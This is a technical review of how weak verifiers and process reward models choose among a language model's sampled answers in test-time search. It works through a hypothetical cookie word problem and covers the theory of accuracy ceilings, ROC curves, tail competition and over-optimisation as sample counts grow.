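# Weak verifiers and process reward models in test-time search over a stronger model's answers

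## How a verifier chooses among a generator's answers

Test-time search methods aim to get more accurate answers from a language model without retraining it. The model, called the generator, writes several answers to a question, or several beginnings of answers. A second program, called the verifier, chooses among them without access to the correct answer. Researchers call the computation this uses test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

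Search over a language model's answers is possible because the model picks its words partly at random. Given the same question ten times, it will usually write ten different solutions, some right and some wrong. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained two separate networks on grade-school arithmetic, one to write solutions and one to estimate the probability that a given solution is right. Much later work keeps that division, and the verifier is often the smaller or less able of the two. A recurring question in research on weak verifiers is how much their choices help as the number of candidates grows.

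### Choosing among complete answers

In one problem from Cobbe and colleagues' paper, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies each, and 16 people share them equally. The problem asks how many cookies each person gets, and the answer is 6. Suppose a generator writes the four solutions below, in this order, and a verifier gives each one a score between 0 and 1. The solutions and scores are hypothetical, chosen so that the methods disagree.

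| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 8 × 12 = 86 cookies | 86 ÷ 16 is about 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | A batch is 12 cookies | 4 × 12 = 48 cookies | 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 8 × 12 = 96 cookies | 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2 × 12 = 24 cookies a batch | 4 × 24 = 96 cookies | 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.55 |

Solution 1 contains a slip in multiplication. Solution 2 misreads the question, and everything after the misreading is sound arithmetic.

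The simplest method, best-of-N, samples N complete answers, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues used N = 100. With the four solutions above, best-of-4 returns solution 2, which gives Beth's guests 3 cookies each. One overrated answer is enough to cause this because best-of-N does not count how many other solutions agree with the winner.

Score-weighted voting does take account of it. The method groups the solutions by final answer, adds up the scores within each group and returns the answer with the largest total. If $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$ and $V_i$ its score, the method returns

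$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)\, V_i .$$

Here the answer 6 gets 0.70 + 0.55 = 1.25, against 0.80 for 3 and 0.20 for 5, so the vote returns 6. Setting every score to 1 gives plain majority voting, also called self-consistency, which needs no verifier. Voting favors a mistake that many samples share, because their scores add up. If two of the four solutions had misread the question and scored 0.80 each, the answer 3 would have won with 1.60. The method also needs final answers that a program can match exactly, as Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. It therefore suits numbers but not essays or proofs, where no two samples come out the same.

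In accept/reject sampling, the generator writes one answer at a time, and the search ends when the verifier accepts one. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier rejects solution 1 and accepts solution 2, so the search returns the answer 3 and the generator never writes solutions 3 and 4. A verifier's true-accept rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. When the 0.5 threshold is applied to all four solutions, the true-accept rate is 2/2 and the false-accept rate is 1/2. A stricter threshold of 0.6 rejects the correct solution 4 but still accepts the wrong solution 2. At 0.85 the verifier rejects all four, and the generator keeps writing until an answer is accepted or the budget runs out.

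### Coverage and selected accuracy

In *Large Language Monkeys*, a study of repeated sampling, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) separate two things that all these methods depend on: whether a correct answer is among the samples, and whether it can be identified. The first is coverage, or pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. The useful quantity for the second is selected accuracy, the chance that the returned answer is correct.

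To estimate coverage, an experimenter with an answer key draws N samples for a problem and counts the correct ones, C. For any budget k up to N, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the probability that k samples taken from the N, without putting any back, are all wrong. The cookie problem has N = 4 and C = 2, which gives 1/2 for a single sample, 5/6 for two and 1 for three or more.

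Two of the four solutions are correct, so coverage at four samples is complete and a random pick would be right half the time. Best-of-4 still returns a wrong answer. The verification gain is accuracy after selection minus the accuracy of a single sample. Both selection rules use the same scores, but on this problem the gain is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for best-of-4 and 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for the weighted vote.

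Coverage is the upper limit on the accuracy of any method that returns one of its own samples. Selected accuracy can fall as the number of samples grows, but coverage cannot, because another sample never removes a correct answer. A coverage curve therefore shows the accuracy a perfect verifier would achieve, and the gap between that curve and selected accuracy shows how much a real verifier could improve.

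### Kinds of verifier

Some verifiers are ordinary programs. Unit tests run a piece of code on fixed inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean checks a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows by the rules. A wrong program can pass unit tests if they don't include an input on which it fails. A proof that Lean accepts does prove the formal statement, so the remaining doubt is whether that statement correctly expresses the original question.

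Most questions allow neither, so the verifier is usually a trained model. An outcome reward model, or ORM, gives one score to a complete answer. Its training data are easy to produce. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the label. The usual training objective is cross-entropy. For a label $y$ and a score $r$, the penalty is $-[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,]$, which grows as the score moves away from the label. A known flaw of these labels is that a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct.

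A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of the reasoning. In the cookie problem it would give three scores per solution where the ORM gives one. The number of scores doesn't always distinguish the two, because Uesato and colleagues also had their ORM make a prediction after every step. Their models differed in the training labels. The ORM learned to predict whether the finished solution would reach the right answer, while the PRM learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct.

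Generative verifiers write out their checking before they give a verdict. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) use off-the-shelf language models as generative verifiers, without further training. They prompt each model to check one aspect of a solution, perhaps by going through it line by line, and to end with True or False. They then choose the solution with the most approvals. Suppose one verifier checks the arithmetic of the cookie solutions and another compares each solution with the wording of the question. The arithmetic check approves solutions 2, 3 and 4. The comparison ought to reject solution 2, which leaves 3 and 4 with two approvals each. A verifier that checks only one aspect can also approve a wrong solution because that aspect is irrelevant to the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a verifier told to check unit conversions approves a wrong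 solution to a problem that has no units to convert.

### Where step scores come from

Training a PRM requires labels for individual steps, and the most direct way to get them is to ask people. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained false information or if someone would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Every step before it got the label "correct", and that step and all later ones got "incorrect". Under this rule all three steps of solution 2 are incorrect, including 48 ÷ 16 = 3, even though that calculation is right. The annotators produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), had people mark steps as good, bad or neutral, again only as far as the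 first error.

Human labelling is slow and costly, especially when the mathematics is hard. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. They took a training problem with a known answer, cut a solution off after some step, and had a language model finish it several times from that point (eight times, in their experiments). The soft label for the step is the fraction of these continuations that reached the known answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one did, and 0 otherwise.

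If solution 1 is cut off after "8 × 12 = 86 cookies", seven of eight continuations might carry on with 86 and fail, while the eighth corrects the error and reaches 6. The soft label is then 0.125, which looks about right, but the hard label is 1, the same as for a correct step. If the solution is instead cut off after "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" and six of the eight continuations succeed, this correct step gets a soft label of only 0.75, because the model continuing it made its own mistakes in the other two. The label therefore measures the step and the continuing model together. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explicitly writes the label as a function of the model that samples the continuations. Sampling also shares the flaw in outcome labels, because the estimate still depends on the final answer, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*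 (2026) observes. *FreePRM* (2025) lists other labeling methods that use binary search to find the faulty step or combine sampling with a language model that judges each step.

"PRM score" has two meanings in the literature, depending on how the training labels were made, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) warns about this. With labels like those of Uesato and colleagues, the score estimates whether the reasoning is correct. With sampled labels, it estimates the chance that a particular model will eventually succeed if it continues from that step. The two can differ when a step is correct but unpromising, or when it contains a mistake that the generator tends to repair.

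Best-of-N needs one score per solution, so the step scores must be combined. Suppose a PRM scores the cookie solutions as follows.

| Solution | Final answer | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.95, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.36 | **0.90** |
| 3 | 6 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.68** | 0.80 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | **0.85** | 0.61 | 0.85 |

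The three rules pick three different solutions. *Math-Shepherd* uses the minimum, which treats a solution as no better than its worst step, so one unfairly low score can rule out a good solution. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which treats the scores as probabilities and estimates the chance that every step is correct. The product penalizes long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, slightly less than solution 4 gets for three steps at 0.85. The last-step rule uses only the final score. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, preferred it for a PRM they had trained on soft labels, and suspected that the labels were why it worked better for them. With such labels, the last score is already a prediction about the whole solution, so the PRM functions as an ORM. Another option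 is to average the scores, which *FunPRM* (2026), a paper on code generation, describes as typical.

### Searching step by step

A PRM can also act while the solutions are still under construction. Beam search, in the version of Snell and colleagues, runs with N beams and a beam width M:

1. The generator writes N first steps.
2. The PRM scores them.
3. The search keeps the best N/M and discards the others.
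4. From each survivor the generator writes M next steps, which brings the number back to N, and the procedure returns to scoring.

The search ends when the solutions do, or after 40 rounds, and a score-weighted vote picks the final answer.

With N = 4 and M = 2, the four first steps in the cookie problem score 0.95, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.85. The search keeps the two copies of "8 dozen" and drops both the misreading and the valid step "24 cookies a batch". If the generator then writes "86 cookies" once, scored 0.10, and "96 cookies" three times, scored 0.90 each, two copies of "96 cookies" survive, and dividing by 16 gives 6. Beam search succeeds here where best-of-4 failed because the PRM gave the misreading only 0.50. If several samples had shared the misreading and the PRM had scored it above the rest, every surviving beam would have contained it, and correct division would have given 3.

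In best-of-N, the verifier does not affect which answers the generator produces, so coverage depends on the generator alone. In beam search, the PRM prunes partial solutions after each round, and a bad score in the first round can discard one that would have led to the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues used the extreme version, keeping only the top-scoring step in each round, to produce training data for their generator.

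The score of an unfinished solution can rate the steps so far or predict the final outcome. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) compares beam search using each kind of score. Lookahead search estimates the outcome by simulation. Before it scores a step, the generator writes up to k further steps, always choosing the most probable next word, and the PRM's score at the end of this rollout becomes the score of the step. Snell and colleagues measure the computation as N × (k + 1) samples, so a lookahead of two steps triples it.

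Lookahead should help an accurate PRM, because later scores are based on more of the solution. In the example, however, it would hurt by moving the misreading from the bottom of the list to the top. Completing the misreading gives solution 2, which has a last score of 0.90. Completing "24 cookies a batch" gives 0.85, and completing "8 dozen" gives 0.80 if the generator multiplies correctly.

Beam search and lookahead are simple forms of tree search. The problem is the root of the tree and every possible next step is a branch. Beth's cookies give three branches at the root (8 dozen, 12 a batch, 24 a batch), and the first divides again into 86 and 96. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known general method, goes through the tree many times. It favours branches with high scores but reserves some visits for less-explored ones, extends the branch it reaches, and uses the resulting score to update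 the earlier steps. It could therefore return to "24 cookies a batch" long after beam search had dropped it. Snell and colleagues describe lookahead search as Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration. They reason that exploration mostly helps in learning to value positions, and a trained PRM already supplies those values. Lookahead search therefore relies heavily on the PRM's scores. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, says that the success of any search algorithm depends on the quality of its reward function.

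### What "weak" means, and why it matters for supervision

The term "weak verifier" has three meanings in the literature. The verifier may have fewer parameters than the generator, use less computation per verdict, or be worse than the generator at solving the task itself.

A small model often takes little compute to run and is poor at solving problems itself, but these properties don't always go together. Lean is small, takes little compute, and solves nothing unaided, yet no generator, however capable, can get an invalid proof past it unless the checker has a bug. Snell and colleagues trained their PRM from the same base model as the generator. It is the same size but still takes little compute to run, since a model can score a finished solution in one pass but must write a solution word by word. Lifshitz and colleagues pair small language models with a stronger generator. When many small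 verifiers each write out a long check, the checking may well take more compute than the answer did.

A model that is worse at solving a problem may not be worse at checking a solution. Cobbe and colleagues assumed that checking is generally easier than solving, and it often is. For example, it is easy to confirm that 6 × 16 = 96. But to catch the error in solution 2, a verifier has to read the question correctly, which the generator failed to do.

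Weak verifiers interest people who study the supervision of AI systems because they stand in for a supervisor less able than the system it judges. People would be in that position if they had to assess work beyond their own competence. Burns and colleagues posed the training version of this problem in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalization. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and asked how far the strong models could surpass their supervisors. Lifshitz and colleagues use the same phrase for weak verifiers that choose among a stronger model's answers. Unlike training on weak labels, search leaves the strong model's weights unchanged, so any gain or loss comes from the verifier's choices.

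The verifier's number is a proxy score, a stand-in for the true score, which is the quality it should measure. Selection pressure is how strongly a search favours high proxy scores, and it grows with N or with the number of branches compared. Each extra candidate is another chance of a correct answer, but also of a wrong one that the verifier overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when more selection pressure keeps raising the proxy score while the true score falls. The cookie solutions provide a small example. Given only solutions 1 and 4, best-of-N with the scores in the first table returns 6. Adding solution 2 raises the winning score from 0.55 to 0.80 and changes the answer to 3.

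## Theory: what more samples can buy when the verifier makes mistakes

A generator that can solve a problem will solve it at least once in enough attempts, so coverage approaches 100%. The accuracy of the answers the verifier selects usually approaches a lower limit, which depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and which wrong answers it scores highest. For accept/reject sampling and best-of-N, probability theory gives this limit exactly.

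### The ceiling on accept/reject sampling

Take one problem that the generator solves with probability $p$ on a single attempt, and write TAR and FAR for the verifier's true-accept and false-accept rates. Each attempt yields a correct answer that the verifier accepts with probability $p \cdot \text{TAR}$, and a wrong answer that it accepts with probability $(1-p) \cdot \text{FAR}$. Accept/reject sampling returns the first accepted answer, so its accuracy is the correct share of everything the verifier accepts:

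$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TAR}}{p \cdot \text{TAR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FAR}} .$$

Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept an answer, but it does not change the probability that an accepted answer is right.

When a verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by TAR/FAR. For a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, this ratio is 9. On a problem with p = 0.2, odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, so 69% of accepted answers are correct. On a problem with p = 0.01, odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, so 8% of accepted answers are correct.

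Real searches have a budget. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact accuracy for a search that may draw at most N samples, where a run without any accepted answer counts as a failure. If $s = p \cdot \text{TAR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FAR}$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a given sample, the accuracy is the ceiling multiplied by $1-(1-s)^N$. For the same verifier and the same two problems, the formula gives these values:

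| Samples | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Selected accuracy, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Selected accuracy, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 63% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 69% | 100% | 8% |

On the harder problem, going from 100 samples to 1,000 raises coverage from 63% to nearly 100% but does not change selected accuracy. To reach 90% accuracy on that problem with the same true-accept rate, the verifier would have to accept only about one in a thousand wrong answers.

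The top row shows a smaller loss. With a single sample, the search does slightly worse than with no verifier, because the verifier rejects some correct answers and there is no second attempt. Iyengar found this in data from a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Filtering one attempt per issue through a language-model verifier cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

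Subtracting $p$ from the ceiling gives the verification gain of an unlimited search:

$$\frac{p(1-p)(\text{TAR}-\text{FAR})}{s} .$$

In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent expression by treating selection as moving probability from the generator's distribution of answers to an ideal one. The difference TAR − FAR is Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. If it is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and no amount of sampling improves accuracy. If it is negative, selection lowers accuracy.

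### Easy and hard problems together

Because benchmark problems vary widely in difficulty, pooling accepted answers across problems before computing accuracy gives the wrong result. Suppose a benchmark consists of the two problems above. Unlimited accept/reject sampling gets 69% on one and 8% on the other, for an average of 39%. If an experimenter instead draws 100 samples for each problem and pools the accepted answers, the easier problem contributes about 26, of which 18 are correct, and the harder one contributes about 11, of which one is correct. The pooled accuracy is 51%.

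Accuracy measured over all accepted answers pooled together overstates the accuracy a user gets, because the easier problem contributes more of those answers. The user gets one answer to each problem, however many the verifier would have accepted.

Average success rates can also overstate coverage. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has an average success rate of 27% on a sample of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Using the measured rate for each problem gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

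The verifier's acceptance rates can also vary with question difficulty. Iyengar used the formula to predict how much a search on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, would gain from nine verdicts per answer instead of one. With one pair of acceptance rates for the whole benchmark, the formula predicted a gain of 10.0 percentage points at 64 samples, but the real gain was 4.8. With each question's own rates, it predicted 4.6.

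### Checking the same answer again

Repeated checking could turn a weak verifier into a strong one if the checks made independent mistakes. Suppose nine such checks, each with the rates above, decide by majority. The false-accept rate then drops from 10% to about 0.09%, the true-accept rate rises to 99.9%, and the ceiling on the harder problem rises from 8% to 92%.

In practice the mistakes are far from independent. A verifier that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, and other verifiers tend to accept it too. Iyengar examined eight language models that had each judged Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to the competition problems in MATH-500. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the same wrong answer. A majority vote among such judges makes the shared error more certain.

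Iyengar shows that taking a majority vote over several verifier calls lowers the ceiling exactly when it multiplies the false-accept rate by a larger factor than the true-accept rate. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied false acceptances by 1.052 and true acceptances by 1.026. By that pooled measure the extra calls did slight harm, and the measured accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, the same change cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true acceptances by 7%, so the extra calls helped. The judges and voting rule were the same on both benchmarks, so an experimenter would have needed labelled answers to predict whether extra calls would help.

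### ROC curves and the choice of method

A verifier that gives scores has a separate pair of rates for each acceptance threshold. Plotting the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate for all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the origin, where the threshold is so strict that the verifier accepts nothing, and ends at the top right, where the verifier accepts everything.

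In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that on any single problem, the accuracy of both accept/reject sampling and best-of-N depends on the generator and verifier only through this curve and $p$. The slope of the curve at a given threshold is the frequency of that score among correct answers divided by its frequency among wrong ones. If the curve is concave, meaning its slope only decreases from left to right, a higher score is always stronger evidence that an answer is correct.

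If the curve is concave, more computation doesn't make either method worse, whether it goes to a larger N in best-of-N or to the longer search that a stricter threshold requires in accept/reject sampling. Dorner and colleagues show that, in this case, accept/reject sampling matches or beats best-of-N at the same average number of samples.

With the pass/fail verifier from the earlier example, on the problem with p = 0.2, accept/reject sampling draws 3.8 samples on average and is right 69% of the time. Best-of-4, with ties broken at random, is right 49% of the time, because four samples often include none that the verifier accepts. Accept/reject sampling stops as soon as the verifier accepts a sample, so it can draw more than four when the first four are rejected and still average fewer than four. Best-of-N also reaches 69% by N = 16. It lets the user fix the number of samples beforehand and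 generate them all in parallel, neither of which is easy with accept/reject sampling.

The two methods meet at the same limit. If the ROC curve leaves the origin with slope $r$, the accuracy of both tends to

$$\frac{r\,p}{r\,p + (1-p)} ,$$

which is the earlier ceiling with $r$ in place of TAR/FAR. The slope at the origin describes only the highest-scored answers. With p = 0.2, a slope of 9 gives 69% and a slope of 100 gives 96%.

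The cookie problem from the previous section shows what happens when the ROC curve is not concave. Suppose the generator produces each of its four solutions with equal probability and the verifier's scores stay the same. The misreading has the top score of 0.80, so best-of-N is right only if the misreading never turns up and at least one correct solution does. This happens with probability $(3/4)^N - (1/4)^N$, which is 50% for one or two samples, 31% for four and 6% for ten. The ROC curve has a slope of zero at the origin because the first answer to pass as the threshold is lowered is wrong. Accept/reject sampling with a threshold of 0.5 is right 67% of the time, however many samples it may draw. A threshold of 0.75 would accept only the misreading.

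For answers that are either right or wrong, then, best-of-N accuracy can decline only if the verifier's ROC curve is non-concave somewhere. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a decline can't, in general, be predicted from accuracy at small N. For any record of best-of-N accuracy up to some budget, there are verifiers that match the record arbitrarily closely and then go on to 0% or to 100% as N grows. This is possible because accuracy at very large N depends on the part of the curve next to the origin, and changing that small part hardly affects the area under the whole curve, on which accuracy at N = 2 depends.

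Their experiments fit the formulas closely. For single questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, they sampled and scored 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curve and compared the predicted accuracies with simulated searches. They used the same 1,000 answers for the predictions and the simulations, so this tests the mathematics more than the ability to forecast. On the whole of GSM8K, two verifiers of different sizes gave the same accuracy at small budgets but clearly different accuracies at larger ones. Both verifiers were larger than the generator, but the difficulty of extrapolating from small budgets does not depend on size.

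Labelled data and a good model of the verifier sometimes make it possible to forecast accuracy at larger sample counts. Starting from 32 labelled samples per problem, Iyengar predicted accept/reject accuracy up to 8,192 samples with an average error of 1.9 points, against 7.6 for a curve fitted to the early results. The verifier in that test was simulated, and its errors followed the model's assumptions. When Iyengar forecast the results of selecting top-scored attempts on real software issues, the fitted curve did better, with an error of 1.6 points against 3.3.

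### Best-of-N as a contest between top scores

Best-of-N returns a correct answer exactly when the best correct answer outscores the best-scored wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes this condition using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the maximum of a sample grows with its size.

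Going from one sample to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. At large N, the result depends only on whether correct or wrong answers have the heavier upper tail in their score distribution. Each of these two conditions can favor correct or wrong answers, which gives four phases.

| From one sample to two | As N grows without limit | Typical curve |
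|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | Toward 100% | Steady improvement |
| Accuracy falls | Toward 100% | Decline, then recovery |
| Accuracy rises | Toward 0% | Improvement, then decline |
| Accuracy falls | Toward 0% | Steady decline |

Accuracy can also settle somewhere in between. Yano and colleagues expect this to be rare, because with normally distributed scores it requires correct and wrong answers to have the same score distribution. Pass/fail verifiers, which give only two scores, are an exception. Any such verifier that accepts some correct and some wrong answers leads to an intermediate ceiling like those computed above.

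Over-optimisation means that accuracy rises and then falls as N grows. If scores are normally distributed, there is a simple condition for it. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. Over-optimisation occurs if $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$. At small N, most scores are near the middle of their distributions, so the higher mean favours correct answers. As N grows, the highest scores are increasingly outliers, and these are more likely to belong to wrong answers because their scores are more spread out.

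The turning point follows from the rate at which a maximum grows. The largest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where log is the natural logarithm. Setting the two maxima equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the means differ by 1, $n^\star$ is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, about 259 when they differ by 0.3, and about 268,000 when they differ by 0.2. A small change in the gap between the standard deviations can therefore determine whether a verifier fails after a few samples or after hundreds of thousands. An estimate of $n^\star$ from a modest number of scores could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

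The formula is also only a first approximation. It gives the point where the typical top wrong score catches up with the typical top correct score, and accuracy may not peak exactly there. It leaves out $p$ too. On a hard problem most samples are wrong, so wrong answers have more chances to get an extreme score, and the top wrong score should catch up earlier.

Yano and colleagues tested their theory on real scores, using answers that Brown and colleagues had released for their study of repeated sampling. The data cover 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with 10,000 answers each, from mathematics, formal proof and programming benchmarks. Yano and colleagues scored the answers with six reward models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, then simulated best-of-N by repeatedly drawing from the scored answers. Correct answers had the higher mean score across settings, and wrong answers often had the larger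 variance, a combination that in their theory eventually makes best-of-N decline. One of the six models was a notable exception. In the simulations, best-of-N often improved more slowly than coverage and then levelled off, and in some settings it fell.

The check supports the theory's components better than its numerical predictions. In a comparison on synthetic normal scores, $n^\star$ agreed well with the best N, but real scores are only roughly normal. A distribution that looks normal for most answers can still behave differently among the top few in 10,000, which determine which answer is selected when N is large.

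The contest also explains why a verifier can be good on average but poor at picking a correct answer. Iyengar tested the combined score from Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that merges many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest combined score was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when answers were selected by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the same method was right about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% from asking a single judge once.

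### How far selection can move the answers

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample. If the generator produces an answer once in a million attempts, best-of-N with N = 1,024 has at most about a 0.1% chance of returning it.

The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages, over the answers a search returns, the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that for best-of-N

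$$\text{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N} .$$

The expression can be derived by ranking all possible answers by score on a scale $u$ from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of $N$ samples lands at $u$ with density $N u^{N-1}$, and the average of $\log (N u^{N-1})$ under that density equals the right-hand side.

The bound is 1.84 nats (units of natural logarithm) at N = 16 and 5.93 nats at N = 1,024, so 64 times as many samples add only about 4 nats. But even a small movement can do damage if the verifier makes an error near the generator's usual output, where it should be most reliable. In the cookie example, the misreading makes up a quarter of the generator's output. A search that returned only the misreading would move the distribution by log 4, or 1.39 nats, which is less than the bound at N = 16. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*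 (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that distance from the generator does not by itself determine how vulnerable a search is.

A useful bound therefore has to include the verifier's error. Huang and colleagues gave one in 2025, and *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) restates it. They measure regret, the average true score of a good reference policy minus that of the search. If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the verifier's scores over the generator's ordinary output, the regret of best-of-N can grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is because selection can make the answers with the largest scoring errors up to N times as common, which multiplies the mean squared error by up to N and its root by up to $\sqrt{N}$.

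Suppose a verifier scores every answer correctly except for 1 in 400, which are worthless but get the highest possible score. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search with N = 16 has a 4% chance of including at least one of these worthless answers, and a search with N = 400 has a 63% chance. If the search includes one, it returns a worthless answer unless a perfect answer ties for the top score.

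Huang and colleagues also proved that any method that works from samples and scores has a regret of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ in some case. $C$ measures how much the reference policy concentrates on answers that the generator rarely writes. If the reference policy returns only correct answers, $C$ is $1/p$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, the lower bound is then about 0.03 for p = 0.2 and 0.13 for p = 0.01. The bound does not grow with N, so best-of-N itself causes part of the loss at large N, and a more cautious selection rule can avoid that part.

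Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, replied in March that this judges best-of-N by the wrong standard. Doubling all of a verifier's scores changes its squared error but none of its choices. Many reward models also learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so the absolute size of a score may mean little. Sriraman and Block instead measure error by how often the verifier and the true score rank two ordinary answers differently. They measure success by the win rate, the chance that the returned answer is truly better than a fresh sample from the generator, with ties counting half. Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal.

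Sriraman and Block disagree with Huang and colleagues only about how to judge open-ended answers that vary in quality. They accept that too large an N still leads to over-optimisation, and the flawed verifier above shows why. It misranks at most about one in 200 pairs of ordinary answers, yet at N = 400 most searches run into its error. Sriraman and Block also point out that Huang and colleagues had already found a tuned best-of-N to be optimal when answers are simply right or wrong. Under both analyses, the user still has to find the right N, which generally takes some independent knowledge of which answers are good. Later work has proposed stopping rules and more pessimistic selection methods to reduce that need.

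### Heavy-tailed errors

The verifier in the last example made rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when such errors dominate. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Most of the paper concerns training, but two of its theorems apply to a search that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold and keeps raising it.

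In one model, the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error. An extremely high proxy score then requires either extreme quality or an extreme error, and the answers that pass a strict threshold mostly have whichever is less rare. If the error has a heavy tail, so that very large values are rare but not vanishingly so, and the true score has a lighter one, the average quality of accepted answers eventually returns to that of an unfiltered sample as the threshold rises. If the tail of the error falls off fast enough and true quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted answers instead grows without bound.

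When answers are either right or wrong, the ROC formula gives the corresponding limits. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the verifier adds a random error, with p = 0.2 again.

| Distribution of the error | ROC slope at the origin | Accuracy in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed, such as a power law | 1 | 20% |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| Normal | Unbounded | 100% |

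The correct answers have the same one-point advantage in every row. Only the shape of the error differs.

When the verifier's error has a heavy tail, accuracy rises and then falls as the threshold increases. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger value $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. A threshold of 2 gives 67% accuracy, a threshold of 3 gives 46%, and a threshold of 10 gives 26%. Accuracy never drops below the generator's 20%, because wrong answers don't tend to get larger errors than correct ones. In the tail comparison of Yano and colleagues, accuracy can eventually fall to 0% because the scores of wrong answers are more spread out.

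Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and, for the larger model, 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, but the larger model's distribution for random sequences was ambiguous. They also ran an optimiser that searches directly for high-scoring sequences. The sequences it found scored only modestly higher, and the chat model would have written the best of them with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$, which is too low for any feasible number of samples to find it.

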